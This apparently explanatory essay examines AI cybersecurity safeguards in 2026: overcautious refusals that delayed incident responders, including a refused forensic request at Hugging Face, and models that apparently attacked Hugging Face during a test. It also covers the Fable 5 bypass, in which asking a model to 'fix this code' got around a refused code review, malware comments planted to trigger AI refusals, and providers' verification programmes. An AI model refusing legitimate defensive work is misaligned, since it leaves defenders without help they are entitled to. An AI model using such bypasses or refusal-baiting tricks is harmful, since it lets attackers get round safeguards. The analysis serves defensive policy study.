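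A refusal can be especially harmful during a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Schneier explains in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that OpenAI was running ExploitGym on the models with their safety filters turned off. Bianco (2026) reports in *The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, that when Hugging Face investigated, its usual cloud model refused the forensic request. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one with downloadable weights). Bianco says that having to switch delayed the response.

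Bianco doesn't give the wording of the request or the length of the delay. Investigators often have to show a model the attacker's commands and code, which is the sort of material that filters look for. Bianco calls the time defenders lose to such refusals the "safety penalty", and says it can arise when they ask a model to explain a working exploit or make disguised malware readable.

These accounts show that safeguards have blocked real defensive work, including work that involved no new exploit, but not how often this happens. Defenders have less reason to write about a useful answer than about a refusal. Some of the critics also sell security services that tighter restrictions make harder to provide.

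### Moving to open-weight models

A blocked defender can rephrase the request, apply for approval, do the work by hand or use another model. Open-weight models are attractive because a security team can run them on its own machines without the provider's filters. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting such models is its business. Bianco doubts that most organisations have the expertise to switch models during an incident.

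Some teams have made the change permanent. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told reporters that American providers' restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models, particularly the GLM family. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions.

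Confidentiality, as well as refusals, can lead researchers to switch to local systems. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, told reporters that his colleagues use leading cloud models mostly to work out how programs function. They find vulnerabilities and build exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves the company's control. An unknown vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so Crowdfense might use local systems for this work even if cloud models never refused.

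Sources disagree about how much defenders lose by switching. Bianco argued in August 2026 that open-weight models had closed most of the gap in reasoning ability, so defenders were putting up with the restrictions for little benefit. But Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that a security firm confirmed a set of bugs found by Mythos 5.2, and that every other leading model the firm had tested missed one in six of them. Anthropic supplied this figure without naming the firm. If it is representative, defenders who give up the strongest model will miss some flaws that others could find.

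Attackers can switch too. Bianco says that after the leading providers banned state-sponsored groups, those groups moved to models on their own machines. A provider's refusals therefore hinder both attackers and defenders, and it is not obvious which group can switch more easily.

A provider's safeguards can also look better than they are when defenders leave. If attackers sent 1% of security requests, as in the earlier example, and half of the defenders' requests then went elsewhere, the attackers' share would rise to about 2%. A larger fraction of refusals would be correct, even though the filter was no better at telling attackers from defenders.

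### Malware that asks for a refusal

In August 2026, the security company ESET reported that attackers had tried to use an AI system's safety rules against the people analysing their malware. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) describes a script designed to download and install another piece of malware. The script came from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy organisations, and it contained a comment asking for help making a nuclear weapon.

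Comments in code are notes for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the program. ESET concluded that the attackers wanted an AI system to notice the dangerous request and stop analysing the rest of the script, and named this technique GuardBreaker. Markovic does not report whether the technique stopped any real analysis, so the case is evidence only that attackers are trying to exploit refusals.

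The attempt could plausibly work because some safeguards judge everything a model reads. An analyst who asks what the script does can trigger the filter with words the attacker put there. A more accurate rule for cyber requests might not help, because the comment is about a nuclear weapon. The system would have to distinguish a comment in the evidence from a user's request for a weapon. Ignoring all text inside files would be risky, because the system would then miss prompt injections.

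The effect of a refusal depends on how the surrounding software handles it. If the software treats a file without a result as safe, the comment could help malware get through. If it sends every refused file to an analyst, the trick takes up defenders' time but may also draw attention to the script. Ordinary scripts almost never contain a request for a nuclear weapon, so finding one is a strong reason for suspicion.

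ESET's Juraj Janosik recommended combining AI with other methods, such as running a program in an isolated environment and watching what it does. The comment in the script would not affect this kind of test, which could detect the download.

### What providers' figures reveal

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of sessions the safeguards wrongly disrupted, not a false-refusal rate.

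The published average also doesn't show differences between users. CovertSwarm objects that "for anyone running security work, that 5% is the job". Suppose the safeguards trigger in 4% of all sessions, which is consistent with the published figure, and always during security work. They would then interrupt 80% of security sessions if those made up 5% of all sessions, but only 10% if they made up 40%.

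Anthropic also published misuse results at launch, but these came from tests rather than real sessions. SC Media reports that Fable's safeguards blocked every offensive task when the testers did not try to evade them. When automated attackers could go back and retry after a block, they succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% with Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple and unlike real cyber work. The results suggest a large improvement over Opus 4.8, but combining them with the figure for real sessions would not show how well the system separates defenders from attackers.

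Later versions blocked less. Anthropic said that with Fable 5.1 some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* describes this as a 60% reduction in false positives. The two figures would match only if every block was a mistake, or if mistaken and correct blocks fell by the same proportion. In November, Pogorelec reported that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, based on early testing in Anthropic's own products. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

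Those last two claims allow a rough estimate. If users sent the same requests to both models, and Fable 5.2 still stopped every harmful request that Fable 5.1 had stopped, then all the blocks that disappeared were mistakes, and at least 60% of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary. These assumptions are strong, because users may have changed what they ask for and Anthropic's robustness tests may not cover everything attackers do. Still, the estimate is consistent with the earlier calculations, in which most blocks are mistaken when attackers send only a small part of the traffic.

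Even this estimate gives the share of blocks that were mistakes, not the share of defenders' requests that were blocked. With 1,000 blocks, 600 of them mistaken, Fable 5.1's false-refusal rate would be 0.6% if defenders had sent 100,000 requests but 30% if they had sent 2,000. Anthropic has not published how many legitimate security requests it receives, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published both error rates for the same traffic.

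Defenders could measure how often safeguards wrongly block their work. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, mainly so that they know when they need an alternative. Because a team knows which of its jobs are authorised, it could also use these records to calculate its false-refusal rate. Combined records from hospitals, software maintainers and testing firms could show which kinds of defensive work are refused most often, but they wouldn't cover the attackers the same safeguards let through.

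## The Fable 5 dispute over "fix this code"

The two requests at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute are public, whereas most complaints about blocked security work leave out what the user asked for. The model refused one request and answered the other, and the US government treated this workaround as a threat to national security.

### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anyone who got past Fable's safeguards might therefore gain capabilities that Anthropic was reserving for those partners.

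Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, but also expressed concern about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those from other companies.

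Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order came at 5:21 p.m. and imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

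Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said the company wanted to prove it had already fixed the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, and the company made more. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

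### Five descriptions of one report

Amazon told reporters that it does not share details of its discussions with governments about security risks. The public descriptions of Amazon's research come from other people, some of whom had not read it.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic asked for her opinion. In her post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. Anthropic described the research twice, first in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, and again when the controls ended. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns. Security specialists who wanted the controls lifted gave their understanding of the research in the *Open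 Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*.

| Source | What the researchers gave the model | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Moussouris | Open-source code with known flaws, and new code with planted flaws | Repaired code, which they turned into scripts that test the patches |
| Anthropic, June 12 | A specific codebase | A small number of known, minor vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, June 30 | Not stated | Several vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one |
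| People who spoke to Axios | Not stated | Proofs of concept |
| Open letter | A section of code chosen by a person | A judgement on whether the code was insecure |

According to Moussouris, who gives the most detailed account, the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". A manual process with several steps then produced the test scripts.

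### A patch test or an exploit demonstration

Moussouris's scripts and Anthropic's demonstration code could be the same thing. A patch test that triggers the flaw is a proof of concept, even if its author doesn't call it one, and "proof of concept" is the term Axios's sources used.

However, Moussouris says people produced the scripts from the model's output, while Anthropic says the model produced the demonstration. She also mentions more than one script, while Anthropic mentions a single case. The model may have written one demonstration while the researchers built the other tests, or Moussouris and Anthropic may be crediting different authors for the same file.

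Who wrote the code matters for judging the safeguards, because Anthropic's filters can block what the model writes but not what people do with it. If the researchers did all the conversion themselves, the model gave them only repaired code.

Neither account describes what the code did when it ran, which could have been anything from causing a crash to something close to an attack. An outsider cannot tell how much the demonstration would have helped an attacker without knowing which flaw was involved. "Patch test" and "exploit demonstration" may both be accurate names for the same file, so the names don't show how dangerous it was.

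Even without a test, the repaired code would have revealed much of the answer to the question that Fable refused. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws. The length check added to the file reader similarly reveals the reader's flaw. A provider that refuses to look for flaws but agrees to repair code in which nobody has yet identified any will reveal much of what it meant to withhold.

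The two requests differ in substance, because the first is for a list of problems and the second is for working code. But answering them requires much of the same analysis, and the answers reveal much of the same information.

### The government's reasons

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied to foreign nationals of every country. The order did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

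According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports another concern, that if researchers in the US could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

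Together, these remarks make an argument that holds however minor Amazon's findings were. Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to offer the public without safeguards, and a plain request got past those safeguards within days, so someone else might find a request that gets more dangerous help from the model. Showing that other models could find the same flaws does not address this worry, which is about what else Fable might do.

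The worry was a good reason to run more tests, but to justify withdrawing the model, the government needed evidence that the bypass could give users access to the dangerous abilities. None of the public accounts contains such evidence. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but those accounts don't include the results.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the controls. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the Fable bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a separate report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic raised questions about its motives, but Sacks denied that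 earlier disputes with the company had played a part. Because the government may have had other motives, the severity of its response is weak evidence of how serious the bypass was.

### Proofs of concept and complete attacks

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the open letter, says in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that the White House seemed alarmed by Fable's ability to create proofs of concept. These can serve as a blueprint for an attacker's code, but also help security teams work out how to protect their systems. Stamos says only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains. Nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

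This distinction fits the results of the agent evaluations, in which models reproduced far more flaws than they exploited. But it cannot settle the dispute on its own, because Fable and Mythos are the same model. Only Fable's safeguards kept it from building attack chains, and the government doubted that they would hold. An attacker could also take a proof of concept from Fable and try to develop it with another model.

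The open letter had more than 40 signatories by the evening of June 14 and nearly 150 soon afterwards. They accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into working exploits, but objected that the research concerned whether code was insecure. They argued that any model meant to write secure code has to be able to judge this, so this ability should not count as an offensive capability.

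They are right that defenders need this ability, but attackers can use it too. The number of signatories is also weak evidence about what the researchers did, since Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report.

### Anthropic's tests and the borderline case

After the suspension, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models besides Fable that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it. Six were Anthropic or OpenAI models no more than a generation behind the leading models of the time. The other two were Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, and Kimi K2.7, a model from China.

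 The six were Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Anthropic had a strong stake in this result, and its announcement doesn't give the wording it used or the number of attempts each model needed. But the signatories of the open letter made a similar claim about GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi. If the results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new on the code Amazon chose. The results don't show what the bypass would have given on harder code, because a flaw that Haiku can demonstrate is too easy to show how much more Fable could do.

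Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case and said the bypass had let through only routine defensive work that fell within its safety margin. On this view, Fable was meant to be overcautious when it refused to review the code, and its answer to "fix this code" exposed a gap in that extra caution while the protection against serious attacks remained intact.

Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating bypasses, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its criteria are how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A request to fix some code would score highly for ease of discovery, since any programmer might think of it. But in the draft that Anthropic published in July, a bypass that scores zero on the first criterion is rated only informational,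 without being assessed on the others.

Amazon's finding would probably get that rating, because many other models could do the same. That is reasonable for Amazon's results, but it means the rating depends on which examples researchers try. The same request might score higher on code whose flaws only Fable could find.

### The new classifier and its cost

Before Fable returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When a request is blocked, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could hold that view and still have asked for further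 changes, since safeguards can be strong overall and have a gap.

Anthropic conceded that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The figure of under 5% of sessions comes from Fable's launch, before this classifier existed. Without a false-refusal rate, the 99% figure cannot show that the classifier separates attackers from defenders, because a filter that blocked every request to repair code would score at least as high.

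The switch to Opus 4.8 also limits what the classifier can achieve. Opus 4.8 was among the models that reproduced Amazon's demonstration, so a blocked attacker could get the same code from it unless its own safeguards intervened. The classifier can make a difference only for flaws that Fable would find and Opus would miss, and defenders have the most reason to want Fable for those same flaws.

Moussouris had warned in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defence. She argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that no one could remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. After the relaunch, she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the model had been weakened for defence, since routine coding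 and debugging are defenders' daily work. She added that most of the organisations in greatest need of help would never qualify for Mythos.

She was right about the downside, as Anthropic admitted, though neither of them measured it. Her claim that a fix was impossible went too far if a fix only has to block this technique, which Anthropic did with a filter that left the model's underlying ability unchanged. Her argument is strongest for flaws that nobody has located, because the model has to find them before it can repair them. A model with little ability to find flaws could still patch one that the user pointed out.

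*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days of the relaunch, some users found coding tasks more restricted than in June. This fits Anthropic's admission, but such reports cannot show how often the new classifier caused the restrictions.

### The refused request becomes acceptable

Two months later, on September 1, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that people could use the new model to discover vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, says that anyone may use it to find vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 was therefore supposed to accept a request to review source code for security issues, which Fable 5 had refused in June. Users who wanted such a review would no longer need to ask for a repair instead.

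This does not mean that Anthropic came to see the June refusal as a mistake, since it told Axios that month that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. Even with the written rule, Fable 5.1 may not answer, because it kept a wide safety margin and its classifiers still block some harmless requests.

Cybersecurity interventions fell by about 60% with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic attributes part of the fall to allowing vulnerability discovery. Blocking a code review could be correct under the old rule but a false positive under the new one, so some of the fall may reflect the change in policy rather than a classifier that is better at telling requests apart.

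Anthropic also says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Fable 5 launched before the July classifier was introduced, so this suggests that by September Anthropic had more than offset the false positives the classifier added. But the comparison covers all the safeguards together, so we can't tell from it whether the classifier became more accurate or other safeguards improved enough to compensate.

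Anthropic had meanwhile introduced another way to offer repairs. In August 2026, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they own through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive findings with suggested patches, but cannot give Mythos their own instructions. Anthropic reasons that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm.

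This arrangement stops a customer from asking Mythos for an exploit after receiving a finding, but the findings and patches still reveal where the flaws are. It therefore protects against the later stages of an attack better than the stages that attackers share with defenders, and it depends on customers scanning only their own code.

### What the case can establish

The dispute is one example, involving one research team and a model whose safeguards were set to block a lot of harmless work. The public accounts don't include how many times the researchers tried each request. But the accounts from Moussouris and Anthropic are consistent on the main point, that asking for a repair got past a restriction on asking for vulnerabilities. Closing that gap then deprived some legitimate users of the stronger model's help.

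The case provides much less evidence about the most dangerous requests. No public account describes the researchers obtaining ransomware or a chain of exploits. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. In September it said it had found no evidence of a critical one for Fable 5.1. Testers can miss bypasses, so the safeguards could still fail on these requests, though the Amazon report doesn't show that they would.

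Dangerous requests should also be easier to separate from legitimate ones. "Fix this code" needed no disguise because it accurately described an everyday programming job, and the answer was what an honest programmer would want. Someone who wants ransomware has to hide what the program is for, split the work into parts or find some other trick. Those methods sometimes work, but a filter that can identify what the finished program does could still catch it. With a repaired file, even a correct analysis of every line would not show whether the user meant to install the patch or study it to find the flaw.

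## What identity and authorisation add

Security professionals and courts also have to separate defenders from attackers who do the same technical work. They mostly ask whether the system's owner gave permission, and rarely decide by technique.

### Permission in law and practice

The main US law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, so penetration testers get written permission before they start. The document usually lists the systems they may attack, the dates, the methods they must avoid and someone to call if a system fails. The online shop could let a tester attack its own website, but not its payment company's computers.

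In a bug bounty, a company publishes a list of systems that anyone may test, with conditions such as reporting flaws privately and taking no more data than they need to prove the flaw exists. At an online shop, a researcher who used one test account to read a second test account's invoice would probably be within the rules, but one who used the same flaw to download ten thousand customers' invoices would not. The shop may never learn either researcher's real name, so a person can be authorised without having a verified identity.

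Some researchers test products without asking permission. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who look for flaws to get them fixed, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner. State prosecutors can still bring charges, and companies can still sue.

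Prosecutors and courts can examine the contract, the logs and what the researcher did with the findings. An AI provider has to decide whether to refuse a request before most of this evidence exists. These rules also mainly concern access to other people's computers. The programmer who makes a file that crashes the file reader on a private machine needs nobody's permission, and an attacker who makes the same file at home generally doesn't either. Checking authorisation can therefore help a provider judge a request to attack the live shop, but it is little help with a request for the crashing file.

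### The Wassenaar precedent

Governments have tried regulating security work by its technical content. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013, its members added controls on "intrusion software", largely because companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that later renegotiated the controls, says the wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence, which threatened defenders with catastrophic delays.

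In 2017, after years of renegotiation, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response from some of its export controls. The exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. A researcher can send details of an exploit to the people responsible for fixing the flaw, but may still need a licence to send the same details to a surveillance company.

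Moussouris cites this history as an argument against the Fable order, which barred foreign nationals from using the models, whatever their purpose. The precedent supports exempting defensive work, but an exemption is easier to apply when the recipient is known. A researcher who reports a flaw usually knows who makes the software, while an AI provider has to find out who is asking.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

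OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. It also invited researchers who needed a more permissive model to express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. The rules still prohibited all participants from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation.

In April, OpenAI added a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative. Users already in the scheme could apply for the new model if they were willing to provide further proof that they were defenders.

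OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared answers to the same requests at different levels of access. In one example, a user asked for a proof of concept for a published flaw in web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, or offered safer help such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote an exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to run it on. The user then asked to run the exploit against a live site. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a program to do so and tested it on a local server.

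OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be more skilled, so the comparison shows a difference in policy. The published request to attack the live site contains no evidence that the site's owner had agreed. Presumably OpenAI relied on its checks of the customer and the customer's promise to stay within the law.

Many defenders still faced high refusal rates from leading models that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosened the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red added models trained for security testing. OpenAI measured how often models completed requests for advanced work, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login.

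| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says Blue removed the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference in its test because the model was still trained to refuse. The filters that caused most refusals in CyberDualEval may likewise have been stopping requests that the models would have refused anyway. OpenAI's test covers the later stages of an attack, so it does not show how much Blue helps someone who is confirming a bug report. It also measures only the model's willingness to help, and an attacker who obtained Red access could expect the same 95%.

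OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber in November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Red customers need separate approval to use it. Johnson (2026) describes in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* stricter identity and account checks, more monitoring, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when someone requests high-risk actions.

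Individuals can currently apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is logging in. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. Organisations have a separate review, which can cover their security expertise and the work they want to do. Even after approval, the ordinary safeguards apply until someone turns Daybreak on for the request.

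Blue also offers less than it did in August, when it loosened the safeguards on OpenAI's leading general model. Under the terms OpenAI published at the end of November, only Red loosens the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. The programmer repairing the file reader could use Blue with an older or smaller model, but would lose the strongest model's help with the steps its safeguards block.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

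Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme had a single level of access. It now has three tiers, each including the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table follows the terms in force at the start of December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
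| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose.

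An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and confirm that they use certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A volunteer maintainer can now apply to use Mythos, which was limited to a small number of partners in June. Mythos costs extra on the cheapest paid plan.

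Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Company security teams must show that their employer runs a proper security programme. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth with the US government.

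Both companies in effect use identity checks to handle the steps that their public rules leave unclear. Anthropic lists confirming vulnerabilities under Defense Access, and OpenAI lists patch validation under Blue. This gives the programmer a way to find a bug, fix it and check the fix, but only after applying for access, so confirming even an ordinary bug can now require a photo ID.

### Google and Microsoft

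*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, in September. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that it had more than 650 partners by late October. Google aims the program at governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Applicants go through a background check and may give access only to their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams. They must log use of the models and may not pass the access on.

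Shao reports that Fairwind offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails. Google also gave selected defenders its newer Gemini 4 Carbon before releasing it to developers and businesses. Early access can help defenders even if attackers eventually get the same model, because defenders can find and patch some flaws first.

Microsoft has taken a different approach with a system codenamed MDASH, which finds flaws, confirms them and helps repair them. Microsoft (2026) invited customers to join a private preview. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*, a small Microsoft model handles about 90% of the queries within MDASH and passes the harder ones to GPT-5.4. Customers in the preview get a finished security product rather than a general model with fewer refusals.

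### Identity, trustworthiness and the target

These programmes can make it easy to confuse who a user is, whether the user is honest and whether the user is authorised to test a particular system. A provider may know exactly who a user is without knowing whether the user is honest. An honest tester may attack the wrong system, perhaps because the client gave another company's address. OpenAI recognised in its May announcement that wider access would require more confidence in who is using the model, what they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

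| Programme | Who the user is | Whether the user is trustworthy | Whether the target is authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Checks the individual or organisation | Reviews risk and intended use | Relies on the user to stay within permission |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Checks the organisation more strictly | Reviews risk and intended use | Relies on the organisation to stay within permission |
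| Anthropic, Defense Access | Checks photo ID or business details | Reviews a description of the work | Relies on the user to stay within permission |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Checks the organisation | Reviews credentials or past work | In-house teams confirm that they get approval before each test |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Checks the organisation | Reviews it in depth with the US government | Requires evidence of authority to test that type of system |
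| Google, Fairwind | Checks the applicant's background | Checks the applicant's background | Limits access to internal teams |

The checks on targets are the weakest. A contract from last year can show that a firm does real penetration tests, but not that its next target has agreed to one. Specialized Access comes closest to checking the target, but it applies to a type of system rather than to each test.

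Anthropic already makes customers who use Claude through a cloud company run a command or create a special role to prove that they control the cloud account. A provider could similarly give the online shop a code to publish on its website to prove that it controls the site. This would stop an approved tester from mistakenly attacking a stranger's site. But an intruder who had already taken over a site could publish the code too.

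OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Cyber to follow instructions about which systems it may access, partly with a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This reduces the risk that an agent will exceed the scope its user sets, but it does not establish that the user had a right to set it.

Checking identity and trustworthiness can help a great deal even when the request reveals nothing about the target. In the worked example, an exploit request had about a 17% chance of coming from an attacker. If verification kept out nine attackers in ten and no defenders, that chance would fall to about 2%. The harm from helping an attacker would then have to be about 50 times the benefit of helping a defender to justify refusing, up from about 5 times without verification. The gain would be smaller if the permissive model made each remaining attacker more dangerous.

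### Stolen accounts and insiders

An approved account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. The hacktivist who used stolen API keys for a month shows that key theft happens, and the providers' new rules address it. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. The two higher tiers already require API keys to be turned off. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on the customer's approved list.

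These controls make theft harder but do little about a dishonest employee, who has a real identity and legitimate access. Background checks, which Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, may exclude people with a known record, and limiting the number of users reduces how many employees could misuse the access. Beyond that, the provider and the employer have to detect misuse by monitoring what the employee does, which raises the same difficulties as monitoring any long sequence of work.

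A well-funded attacker might apply through a front company. GTG-1002's operators posed as staff of security companies. To get Red Team Access, they would have needed documents, certifications or a public record. A state could probably produce these, but that would take more effort than typing a false claim.

Verification systems can also fail through the provider's own mistakes. OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It calls the issue its own error but doesn't say whether the original checks had admitted people who should have failed them.

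### Small teams and researchers abroad

Rules that keep out impostors also keep out some genuine defenders. An independent penetration tester cannot get Red or Red Team Access as an individual, and a new testing firm may not have been registered for a year, as Anthropic asks. OpenAI's scheme is unavailable in some regions. Anthropic's reasons why an organisation may not qualify include the legal environment it operates in and the risk that someone will divert the capability or compel the organisation to give access.

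An honest researcher may therefore be denied access because of what their government could demand. The concern is reasonable, since a background check on the researcher cannot stop the government from making that demand. But excluding these researchers may leave users of vulnerable software in their countries less protected, and flaws they would have found may remain in software that everyone uses.

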